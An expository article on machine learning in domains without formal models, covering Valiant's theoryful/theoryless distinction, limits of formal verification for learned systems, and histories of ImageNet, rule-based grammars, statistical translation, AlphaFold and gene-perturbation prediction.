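# Machine learning where no formal model of the domain exists, and what that means for specification and verification

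## What it means for a domain to have no formal model

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples, whereas in conventional programming a person writes out the rules. Its best-known successes are in recognising what a photograph shows, processing human language and predicting the shapes of proteins. People recognise objects and understand sentences without effort, and biologists can observe a protein's shape in the laboratory, but nobody has written rules that let a conventional program do these tasks as well as a learned one.

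A formal model of a domain is a precise mathematical description that can be used to derive how the domain will behave. Astronomers have one for the solar system, but nobody has one for a busy street or a conversation. This matters for safety because a mathematical proof about what a machine will do in the world has to start from a description of that world.

### Theoryful and theoryless

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant coined the terms "theoryful" and "theoryless" for this contrast. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (Valiant, 2013), knowledge is theoryful if it rests on a good predictive theory, typically a mathematical or scientific one, and theoryless otherwise. Predicting a planet's orbit from Newton's laws is theoryful. So is working out the odds on an opponent's hand in a card game, even though the theory gives only probabilities, because a formal model can leave an outcome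 uncertain as long as it describes the uncertainty exactly. Job interviews, investments and the choice of a life partner are theoryless. No equation covers them, partly because nobody can list all the facts that might matter, and partly because even someone who had all the facts might have no sure way to combine them.

Valiant defines "theoryful" and "theoryless" relative to what the decision maker knows. Gravity and mechanics are theoryful to a physicist but theoryless to a bird, which flies without understanding either. Worms burrow without any soil physics, and most people manage their finances adequately without fully understanding the economy. Because the label depends on what someone knows, a subject can stop being theoryless when someone finds a theory of it. An engineer who wants to prove that an aircraft will not stall needs a theory of lift, even though a bird does not. Similarly,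 someone who wants to prove something about a program fitted to examples needs a theory of its domain, even if the program works without one.

A theoryless subject can still be fairly predictable. Banks run learning algorithms on past credit-card purchases to detect fraud with useful statistical accuracy, although no theory of fraud exists and thieves keep inventing new kinds. As Valiant points out, the algorithm may have a thorough theory, but this does not make fraud theoryful. A subject can also be theoryful but unpredictable. A neighbour who intercepts a household's encrypted wireless traffic may know every step of the encryption method and still be unable to decipher the traffic without the key.

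### Three ways a model can be missing

The encryption case shows that "there is no formal model" can mean more than one thing. The phrase is used for three different situations, and people debating AI safety often conflate them.

Some domains have no formal model because nobody has found the laws that govern them, and there may be none stable enough to find. A formal model of such a domain would be a scientific discovery. Valiant gives the example of taste, where no theory predicts which books a given person will like, and that person may change their mind completely next year.

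In some domains the laws are intractable, meaning that scientists have the equations but cannot carry out the calculation at the scale they need. Quantum mechanics covers every atom of a protein in a living cell, but no computer can simulate all those atoms from the equations alone. A faster method of calculation or a good approximation would help.

A domain can lack a formal model because the thing to be recognised has no exact definition, even when the underlying process is fully understood. "Pedestrian" is one such term. A complete physical description of a street would not settle whether a man wheeling a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Someone has to decide what the word covers, and new discoveries or a larger computer would not remove that need.

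The table places six familiar domains by asking about each of these separately.

| Domain | Does anyone know the laws? | Can anyone compute with them? | Does the target have an exact definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planet's orbit | Yes | Yes, very accurately | Yes: a position at a given time |
| Chess | Yes, completely, because people made them up | Legal moves, yes; perfect play, no | Yes: checkmate |
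| Weather | Mostly: the physics of fluids and heat | Approximately, from incomplete measurements | Yes: rain or temperature at a place |
| A protein in a cell | Yes: quantum mechanics | Not directly | Yes: where the atoms sit |
| A street photograph | For the light, yes; for what people do in streets, no | Only for a scene that someone has already described in full | No: "pedestrian" |
| A sentence | No | There is nothing to compute with | No: what it means, or what would be a good reply |

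Chess is the exception, since it has a perfect formal model. Programmers still use machine learning to judge positions because nobody can search the game to its end, so a missing model is only one reason for using machine learning. Predictions about proteins and photographs, which people often group together as things that "cannot be modelled", have to be checked differently. A laboratory can measure whether a predicted protein structure is right, but the label "pedestrian" can only be checked against how people use the word.

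People easily confuse unknown laws with intractable ones, as in an exchange in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay claimed that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rule sets. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, replied that the rule set exists, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter answered that nobody can get from those theories to everyday phenomena, and argued that a highly educated person given only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

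Another participant defended the physics, arguing that physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to quantum chemistry, and how quantum chemistry reduces to fluid dynamics and solid mechanics, and roughly how much accuracy is lost at each step. With unlimited computing power, the fundamental equations would give the correct freezing point of water. But the participant estimated that real computers can directly simulate the forces inside atomic nuclei for only about two nuclear particles, and an oxygen nucleus has sixteen. The participant added that they probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

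Most of this dispute can be settled by asking what the laws will be used for. Omohundro was right that ordinary matter has known laws, and his critics were right that nobody can put those laws directly into a proof about a cell. But a formal model need not be fundamental. Structural engineers calculate with elasticity theory rather than particle physics, and Omohundro himself pointed to the models that each branch of engineering keeps for its own purposes. A domain has a formal model if somebody has worked out an approximation good enough for the purpose and knows where it breaks down. Engineers have done this for steel beams, but nobody has done it for most of what happens in a human body.

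Some problems have all three gaps at once. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans before producing it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that the proof would require quantum chemistry far past the state of the art. The first obstacle is unknown laws and the second is intractable ones. He put the shortfall at a thousand years of microbiology, a figure that is rhetoric, but both obstacles are real. The target, "safe for humans", is also undefined.

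### What a learned system is

A learned system begins as a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Take a program meant to report whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. Its input is the list of pixel values x, and its output is a score between 0 and 1. Write the formula as f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. At the start the parameters are random and so are the scores. People then collect photographs x₁, …, xₙ and attach to each the right answer, y₁, …, yₙ. Training consists of adjusting θ, by a small amount and many times over, so as to shrink the average error on these examples:

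(1/n) · Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Nobody enters a rule about legs, coats or shadows. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Peter Norvig has the programmer tell the machine, "I may not even know how to do it." Pedestrian detection is a common teaching example. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture slides, *Introduction To Machine Learning*, list computer vision among the tasks too complex to program, because people detect objects but have no idea how they do it.

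A low average error on the training photographs is easy to achieve but means little by itself, since a program that stored every photograph with its label would score perfectly. The aim is generalisation, which is good performance on examples outside the training set. Storing examples is not enough for this. For instance, a spam filter that records only which of 100,000 dictionary words occur in a message has 2^100,000 possible inputs, so the exact messages in its training set will almost never recur (Domingos, 2012).

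Theorists make "good performance on new examples" precise by assuming a data distribution D, which gives the probability of each input together with its right answer. Generalisation then means that the average error is small over D, not just over the n collected examples. The card player knows the deck and can calculate the distribution of hands exactly, but the builder of a pedestrian detector doesn't know D and sees only the samples that were collected. Nothing guarantees that D will stay the same, either. Valiant warns that if the world suddenly changes, nobody should expect good generalisation into the future. Engineers call a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

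A trained network has an exact mathematical definition even when the things it deals with, such as streets and pedestrians, have no formal model. Once training stops, the parameters are fixed numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can write out the function they define. If the program draws random numbers, as chatbots do, the probabilities it uses are just as definite. People call such networks black boxes because nobody understands them well enough to look at the numbers and say why a given photograph scored 0.93. As a mathematical object, though, a neural network is better specified than almost anything a biologist or an economist studies.

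Mathematicians and engineers prove theorems about trained networks. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for this work, traces the field from early verifiers that handled only small networks to a wide range of programs that handle larger networks and other kinds of learned model. Most of the effort has gone into local robustness, the property that the answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Size remains a serious obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model of a few billion parameters wildly beyond what the tools can usefully verify, and he adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact can be irrelevant to the program that actually runs. These objections concern how large and awkward the network is, not whether it has a definition.

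A learned model can be fully described in logic even when its domain cannot, as an example from earthquake engineering shows. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines models trained on data from Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict whether ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Each model combines many decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions about the input. The study translated the trained models into logic and used a solver to search for any input at which a prediction broke a stated physical condition. The solver found inconsistencies that ordinary testing and after-the-fact explanations had missed. But the conditions described the physics only in part. Some of their thresholds held only for Christchurch, and because the conditions were necessary but not sufficient, a model that passed every check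 could still contain patterns that make no physical sense.

### Verification as a yes-or-no question

The solver's work there is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a proof holds for every input the statement covers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and systems that decide who may access what as areas where formal verification has become practical. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, has verified its authorisation language Cedar using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Most other software ships without formal verification. Kästner (2025) writes in *Machine Learning in Production* that comprehensive formal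 specifications are rare in practice and that engineers routinely make do with vague or incomplete descriptions in plain text.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as taking three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have, also called the specification. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does not, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of events in which the property fails. Some tools also produce a proof that others can check when the property holds.

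The running example is a car with automated emergency braking. A camera watches the road, a neural network detects and classifies objects in the image, and a controller applies the brakes if a collision threatens. S comprises the network, the controller and the car's machinery. E is everything else that affects the outcome, including other vehicles, pedestrians, the road surface and perhaps the driver. Φ is the requirement that the moving car keep a minimum distance from every other object.

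The full proof for a simplified version of the problem is short. Elementary mechanics gives a stopping distance of v²/2a for a car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 25 metres. If Φ requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from a stationary object ahead, a controller that brakes fully while the object is still at least 27 metres away satisfies Φ.

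The proof is sound, and all its assumptions about the road belong to E. E assumes that the object is stationary and first appears more than 27 metres ahead, and that the road surface allows the brakes to slow the car at 8 m/s². The theorem remains true, but it does not cover a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s² and the car needs 50 metres to stop. The proof also assumes that the controller receives the detection in time, which in the full design depends on the neural network. Including the network in the proof would require adding to E a description of the images a camera may deliver when a person is standing in the road, and nobody has such a description.

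In older applications an exact environment model E was often unnecessary. Seshia and colleagues cite device drivers, the programs that let a computer control hardware such as a printer or disk, and the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. The boundary between system and surroundings is sharp in these cases, and a verifier can let the environment do anything within stated limits. This is safe because a system that works under everything the model allows will also work under the narrower range of conditions that can really occur. They doubt that this approach works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. And if the model permits surrounding vehicles every conceivable manoeuvre, some combination of them will always cause a crash, so the verifier returns many counterexamples that would never occur on a real street.

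Φ can also be hard to get right. A minimum distance is easy to write down, but other requirements reach the engineer as ordinary prose. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine learned software with physical parts, warns that a formula can be grammatically correct and still leave out an important exception. A proof checker will not detect the omission. *AutoAssumption* (2026), on the automated discovery of algorithms for running machine-learning systems, makes the same point about Lean, which checks the proof against the problem statement. Only a human reader can check whether that statement accurately describes the field.

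### The argument

Researchers in several fields have drawn a pessimistic conclusion about learned systems from these materials, often in only a sentence or two. The full argument has two premises.

1. A proof about a deployed system needs a formal S, a formal E and a formal Φ. Seshia and colleagues treat this as the minimum for applying formal verification to AI at all.

2. Engineers choose machine learning where nobody can write E or Φ. The claim was already current at Google a decade ago, when Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, wrote that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot effectively express the desired behaviour without external data. Kästner makes it concrete with two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its specification can point to a section of the tax code. The other returns the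 text spoken in an audio file, and beyond that sentence it is hard to say what would make an output correct. A companion chapter, *When to use Machine Learning*, also recommends learning for problems that are merely very large or that change quickly, and advises against it for accounting totals and aircraft control signals, where people can state the correct behaviour precisely. The premise is about the problems that the chapter calls intrinsically hard, most of which resemble human perception.

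3. So no proof covers what people care about in such systems. *AutoAssumption* contains a mild version: a proof can establish that a language model's decoder samples from exactly the intended distribution, but the quality of the answers depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands, and only benchmarks measure it. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, a single-author preprint, goes much further and calls the whole project of making learned systems safe a logical contradiction, since people use machine learning precisely because they cannot enumerate the safety rules, and would need that same enumeration to make it safe.

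## How learned systems replaced written rules in vision, language and biology

The premise that engineers choose machine learning where nobody can write the rules is partly historical, because people did try to write them. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* traces that ambition to the 1956 workshop proposal that gave the field its name, which conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Researchers spent decades writing descriptions of images and sentences, and biophysicists spent about as long trying to calculate the shapes of proteins from physics. These efforts got further in some domains than in others, and learned systems overtook them by different margins.

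### Vision

Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects in photographs combined handwritten code with machine learning. People wrote the code that turned pixels into features, the values used to describe an image. One popular method, SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), picks out distinctive points in a picture and divides the area around each into a small grid of cells. It records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers per point. The designers reasoned that these numbers would change little if the object were turned, moved or lit differently. Only the final step used learning, when an algorithm fitted a fairly simple classifier to the features. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes such manual feature engineering as the normal practice before deep learning,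 the training of neural networks with many layers.

The contest that ended this practice used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid workers had labelled online. Each year from 2010, every team trained on the same 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and submitted predictions for the same hidden test set. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%. That team used SIFT and a second hand-designed feature, which records whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it.

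In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network that took raw colour values as input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of hand-designed features. Some accounts give 16.4%, the network's error without extra training photographs from a larger release of ImageNet. Two years of refinement had lowered the error of systems using hand-designed features from about 28% to about 26%, and the network cut the remaining error by about two-fifths.

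The network had 60 million parameters, and nobody specified which image features it should detect. Its builders found that, after training, the first layer detected edges at various angles and patches of colour, much like the features people had been designing by hand, but the later layers had no hand-designed counterpart. By 2013 the vast majority of entrants had switched to networks of this type, according to the contest organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained human's roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task.

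Researchers had been training small convolutional networks since the 1980s, but by 2012 labelled photographs and fast graphics processors were more plentiful. The 2012 result therefore shows that learned features beat written ones when a million labelled examples are available, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens with a thousand. The contest also tested programs on photographs drawn from the same source as the training set, so a low error there does not guarantee a low error on photographs from elsewhere.

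### Language

Linguists have had more success writing grammars for computers than most accounts suggest. One of the largest is the English Resource Grammar, which a group at Stanford began in the 1990s. *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) describes it after thirty years of work. The underlying linguistic theory starts from six general patterns, such as the one that joins a subject to a verb phrase, but the working grammar has 300 constructions, 1,400 word classes and a hand-made dictionary of 45,000 entries. Flickinger ran it on 1,993 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and it found at least one analysis for 1,911 (95.9%).

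Coverage dropped as sentences got longer. The grammar could analyse every sentence of up to five words, about three-quarters of those with 41 to 50 words, and seven of the thirteen with more than 50. A sentence counts as covered if the grammar produces any analysis of it, right or wrong.

The growth from six patterns to 300 constructions explains why the work never ends, since every rare construction needs its own rule and there are always more of them. In a collection of about 114,000 analysed sentences, the most common construction occurs 557,081 times, while 30 of the 300 occur fewer than ten times each. When Flickinger tried the grammar on the examples in an 1,800-page reference work on English, the grammar had no rule for "Nobody move", for "I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat", or for "The harder the task, the more she relished it". Flickinger and Bond (2003) had already concluded that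 any broad-coverage grammar must mix very general rules with highly idiosyncratic ones.

A grammar that covered every sentence would still leave the problem of choosing between analyses. The rules of English allow "I saw the man with the telescope" to mean that either person had the telescope, and a long sentence can have thousands of grammatical readings. People use their knowledge of the world to pick the sensible one. The English Resource Grammar's developers trained statistical models to make this choice, using sentences for which a person had marked the right analysis, so even this ambitious written grammar ended up with a learned component.

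A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek had gone much further in that direction, first in speech recognition and then in translation. Peter Brown and colleagues described the method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) · P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence e, and the program estimated it by counting which words follow which in a large body of text. P(f | e) is the probability of the French sentence given the English one. The group estimated it from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. Nobody gave the program a dictionary or grammar of either language, so it began by treating every French word in a pair of sentences as an equally likely match for each English word. It counted the possible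 pairings across all the sentences, revised the probabilities to fit, and then counted again using the revised probabilities. "House" and "chambre" appeared together in many different sentences, so the probability of that pairing rose with each round, while the probabilities of accidental pairings fell.

Brown and colleagues judged the program's output acceptable for 48% of 73 test sentences. In evaluations that the American defence research agency ran a few years later, judges found the text from IBM's system more fluent than that from Systran, an established rule-based product, but less faithful to the original. Learned translation caught up with rule-based systems over many years, without a single result comparable to ImageNet in 2012. One of the largest later improvements was of one learned system over another. In 2016 Google reported that a neural network made 60% fewer translation errors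 on simple sentences than its earlier statistical system.

Today's language models still estimate the probability of a text one piece at a time, each piece given everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To estimate P(e), IBM's 1990 program looked back one word, while current models look back over hundreds of thousands. Developers train these models first on raw text, then on examples and ratings of good answers. In 2026 such models write all the sentence types that the English Resource Grammar lacks, although nobody wrote a rule for any of them. Nguyen notes that the models can solve research-level problems in mathematics and use hundreds of languages, but that they have also failed at simple reversals of word order and at judging whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9 (an error that became notorious in 2024).

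The English Resource Grammar produces a derivation that a linguist can check line by line, and the linguist can identify the rule that makes it reject "very more important". This ability to trace a decision to a rule was lost when language models replaced written grammars, because nobody can identify the rule that makes a language model avoid the same phrase.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids (residues, once they are in the chain), and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. People knew the physical laws that govern folding but did not have enough computing power to apply them. A simulation uses a force field, which is a formula for how strongly the atoms push and pull on one another. The computer calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each time step has to be short enough to follow the fastest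 vibrations between bonded atoms, which happen about 10¹⁴ times a second, as *Sampling of the conformational landscape of small proteins with Monte Carlo methods* explains. With a typical step of two millionths of a nanosecond, simulating one millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps, and many proteins take longer than a millisecond to fold.

Accuracy is also a problem. The energy difference between a folded and an unfolded protein is often small, so even a slight error in the force field can make the wrong shape appear the most stable. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* adds that folding involves the whole chain, which amplifies small errors in individual terms. Even so, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research reported in 2011 that Anton, a special-purpose supercomputer they had built, had folded twelve small, fast-folding proteins by simulating the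 physics. On ordinary computers, *Validation of Molecular Dynamics Simulations for Prediction of Three-Dimensional Structures* tested proteins with 10 to 46 residues. The simulations did reasonably well at around 20 residues but had great difficulty with crambin, which has 46.

CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests prediction methods on proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the fourteenth round, recount its history in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Physical methods had some impressive successes on small proteins but failed to scale, and after the fifth round progress stalled for more than a decade. The most useful clue came from evolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a mutation in the other. Biologists can therefore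 align the sequences of related proteins from many species, find positions that change together, and infer which parts of the chain are in contact. Neural networks used this clue much better than earlier statistical methods had, and were leading the contest by 2018.

CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 by averaging the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 at the 2020 contest, CASP14 (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*), and a median of 87.0 on the hardest category of targets (DeepMind, 2020). CASP's organisers judge that, above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the experiments themselves. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021)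 reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method.

The assessors were suspicious enough to look for a test that no one could cheat on. Lupas's own group had X-ray data for a membrane protein but had failed for almost ten years to determine its structure. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough for the group to solve the structure, and the other entries were too inaccurate to be much use.

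AlphaFold 2's strongest rivals also used neural networks, so the gap between 0.96 and 2.8 ångströms does not show the advantage of learning over physics. Physics-based methods had lost the lead long before. AlphaFold 2 also solved a narrower problem than "protein folding". Lupas and colleagues point out that it gives one static shape, but not how a protein reaches that shape or how it moves when it meets other molecules.

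Researchers have since tried the same approach on DNA. Part of the genome follows an exact rule, a table showing which amino acid each of 64 three-letter words stands for. No comparable rule exists for the much larger part that controls when and where genes are active. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, is a language model trained to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life. Without further training, it can often tell harmful mutations from harmless ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, published in *Nature* in 2026, takes a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements such as gene activity. In its developers' own tests, it matched or beat the best specialised models on nearly every task that involved the effects of mutations. Neither model has had a blind trial comparable to the one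 CASP gave AlphaFold 2.

### Why examples can carry what rules cannot

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi offered an explanation for part of this history: "We can know more than we can tell." He gave the example that a person can pick out one familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this idea Polanyi's paradox. He used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping sooner than cleaning or driving, since a programmer has to be able to state a procedure before a computer can follow it.

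Polanyi also noticed a way round the problem. Police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who could not describe a suspect could still communicate what they knew by using it to choose the right pictures, which together made a usable likeness. Labelling photographs for ImageNet works the same way: a worker who marks a picture "tabby cat" only has to recognise the cat. Each label rules out some settings of the network's parameters, and a million labels rule out so many that the remaining settings make the network label pictures roughly as the workers do. The translators who produced the Canadian parliament's proceedings were also unknowingly labelling sentences.

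This accounts for vision and language but not for proteins, because nobody has tacit knowledge of how a chain of 300 amino acids folds. In that case nature supplies the right answer and a laboratory measures it, slowly and at great expense. AlphaFold 2 depended on structures for around 100,000 different proteins, which biologists had collected over half a century for other reasons. What the successes have in common is a large supply of examples of the very thing that the system had to produce, whether the answers came from people or from experiments. (Why a finite number of examples should be enough is a question about the structure of natural data, which a later section takes up.)

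### Gene perturbation, where learning has not won

Cell biology shows what can happen without such a supply. Biologists can switch individual genes up or down and measure how the activity of all the others changes. They would like to predict the results instead, because 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of single cells, hoping the networks would learn how genes influence one another.

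Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such models and two other deep-learning models. They used an experiment on a line of leukaemia cells in which other researchers had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and on half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The rival was a formula that fits on one line. For a pair A and B it predicts

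ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

where each y is a list of gene activities on a logarithmic scale. If boosting A doubles the activity of some third gene and boosting B quadruples it, the formula predicts that boosting both will multiply it by eight.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula. The formula assumes that the two genes never interact, so a good model should at least find the cases where they do. There were 5,035 such cases among 124,000 possible ones, and no model found them better than a baseline that always predicted no change. For most genes, the output of three of the models did not vary with the perturbation.

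The models also had to predict the effects of genes that were absent from the perturbation data they had trained on. None consistently beat the average over the experiments they had already seen. The only method that consistently outperformed the rest was a simple linear model that had learned its description of each perturbation from a similar experiment on another type of cell. Learning from huge atlases of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers. The kind of data mattered more than the quantity in this comparison, because a few hundred actual interventions are better evidence of what an intervention does than millions of observations of undisturbed cells.

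The study covered only four datasets, all from cell lines that grow well in laboratories, and the three researchers acknowledge both limits. Others have independently reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. In *Systema*, a benchmark on ten datasets, plain averages performed about as well as three leading methods. However, some recent benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question remains open.

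The winning formula is not a theory of the cell. It cannot represent interactions between genes, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues call it incapable of capturing realistic biological complexity. This domain currently has neither a formal model nor a learned system that makes up for the lack of one.

### Prediction and explanation

Scientists disagreed about how to regard such systems well before most of them worked. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Statisticians in the data modelling culture assume a process that might have produced their data, for instance that income is a linear function of years of schooling plus random noise. They estimate the numbers in that formula and interpret them as facts about the world. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown, look for any function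 that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and he thought this had led them to questionable conclusions and kept them from working on many interesting problems.

Breiman's strongest point was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model describes it badly. An analyst might check a linear formula against the data, find no glaring mismatch and report what the coefficients mean. But Breiman observed that many quite different formulas often fit the same data about equally well. If a model predicts new cases accurately, it has at least passed a test it could have failed.

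David Cox, a statistician whose comments the journal printed with the article, replied that the predictions people most need are often about conditions unlike those in the data. His examples were the future course of the human form of mad cow disease and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays. Past accuracy is a weak guide to such predictions, which are hard to make without some understanding of the process. Cox's concern still applies, since the gene-perturbation models failed at this sort of task and distribution shift creates the same difficulty for a car or a medical device.

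Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, took Breiman's side for language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They noted that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, and suggested that researchers stop hoping for a theory as compact as those of physics. They argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They attributed the earlier progress of speech recognition and translation, compared with tasks that look easier, to the supply of examples. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, but they don't routinely write out the grammatical structure of sentences, so researchers have to pay for examples of it.

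The linguist Noam Chomsky has rejected statistical modelling of language as science. At an MIT symposium in 2011, he said that researchers who build these models count it as success to approximate a mass of unanalysed data, a notion of success he called new in the history of science. He has compared the approach with filming the view from an office window. Given enough film, a computer might predict what will blow past next better than any physicist could, but nobody would call that physics. Physicists build artificial situations, such as a ball on a nearly frictionless slope, to find principles that are hidden in the view from the window.

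In his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the aim of science, but he counted it as evidence that a model has got something right. He also disputed Chomsky's 1957 argument that no statistical model could distinguish "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred in English. Pereira later trained a small statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher. The model grouped words that behave alike, so it could estimate probabilities for word sequences that were not in its training text.

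Large language models restarted the argument. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* in 2023 that these models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally well, and so cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that the models acquire grammar without innate rules, something Chomsky's followers had long held to be impossible.

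Researchers have tested the claim about impossible languages. For *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues scrambled English text according to rules that no human language uses and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the results. The model learned ordinary English more easily than the scrambled versions, which counts against Chomsky. But Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with more languages and more kinds of scrambling, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily, so the question remains open. Even if models clearly learned real languages more easily, Piantadosi would still have to account for the fact that children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, while large models train on trillions.

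Biologists had a similar dispute after CASP14, when some objected that nobody can claim to have solved a problem without understanding the solution. Lupas and colleagues dismissed the objection as semantics, and wondered whether the relation between sequence and structure had been too hard for human minds. They are right as far as somebody who needs the shape of a protein is concerned. Chomsky is also right about what a purely predictive system lacks, which is the formal model that a proof would have to start from.

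### The knowledge that designers built in

Learned systems rely on some theory, although both camps tend to describe them as free of it. A network that could represent any function, with no preference among them, would have no basis for treating a new photograph one way rather than another. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of the hypotheses that fit the data over others, and much of the bias in successful systems comes from what their designers knew about the domain. The table lists the main biases of this kind in convolutional networks, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used them, and in AlphaFold 2, as Jumper and colleagues describe it.

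| System | What the designers knew | How they built it in |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Neighbouring pixels belong together | Each unit in an early layer receives only a small patch of the image |
| Convolutional network | A cat is a cat wherever it sits in the picture | The network applies the same weights at every position |
| Convolutional network | A mirrored or slightly shifted photograph shows the same thing | Training includes mirrored and shifted copies |
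| AlphaFold 2 | Related proteins fold alike, and touching residues mutate together | The input includes aligned sequences of related proteins |
| AlphaFold 2 | Known structures of similar proteins are a good starting point | The input can include up to a few such structures as templates |
| AlphaFold 2 | Distances in space obey the triangle inequality | The network updates its estimates for pairs of residues in groups of three |
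| AlphaFold 2 | Turning a molecule round does not change it | Turning the molecule turns the predicted structure with it and changes nothing else |
| AlphaFold 2 | Chemical bonds have standard lengths and angles | Late training penalises violations, and a conventional force field tidies the result |

Sharing weights across positions greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. The first layer of the 2012 network had 96 filters, each looking at a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights. A single unit connected to every colour value in the image would have needed 150,528. Because the designers knew that an object's position hardly affects what it is, the network did not have to learn this separately for each part of the image.

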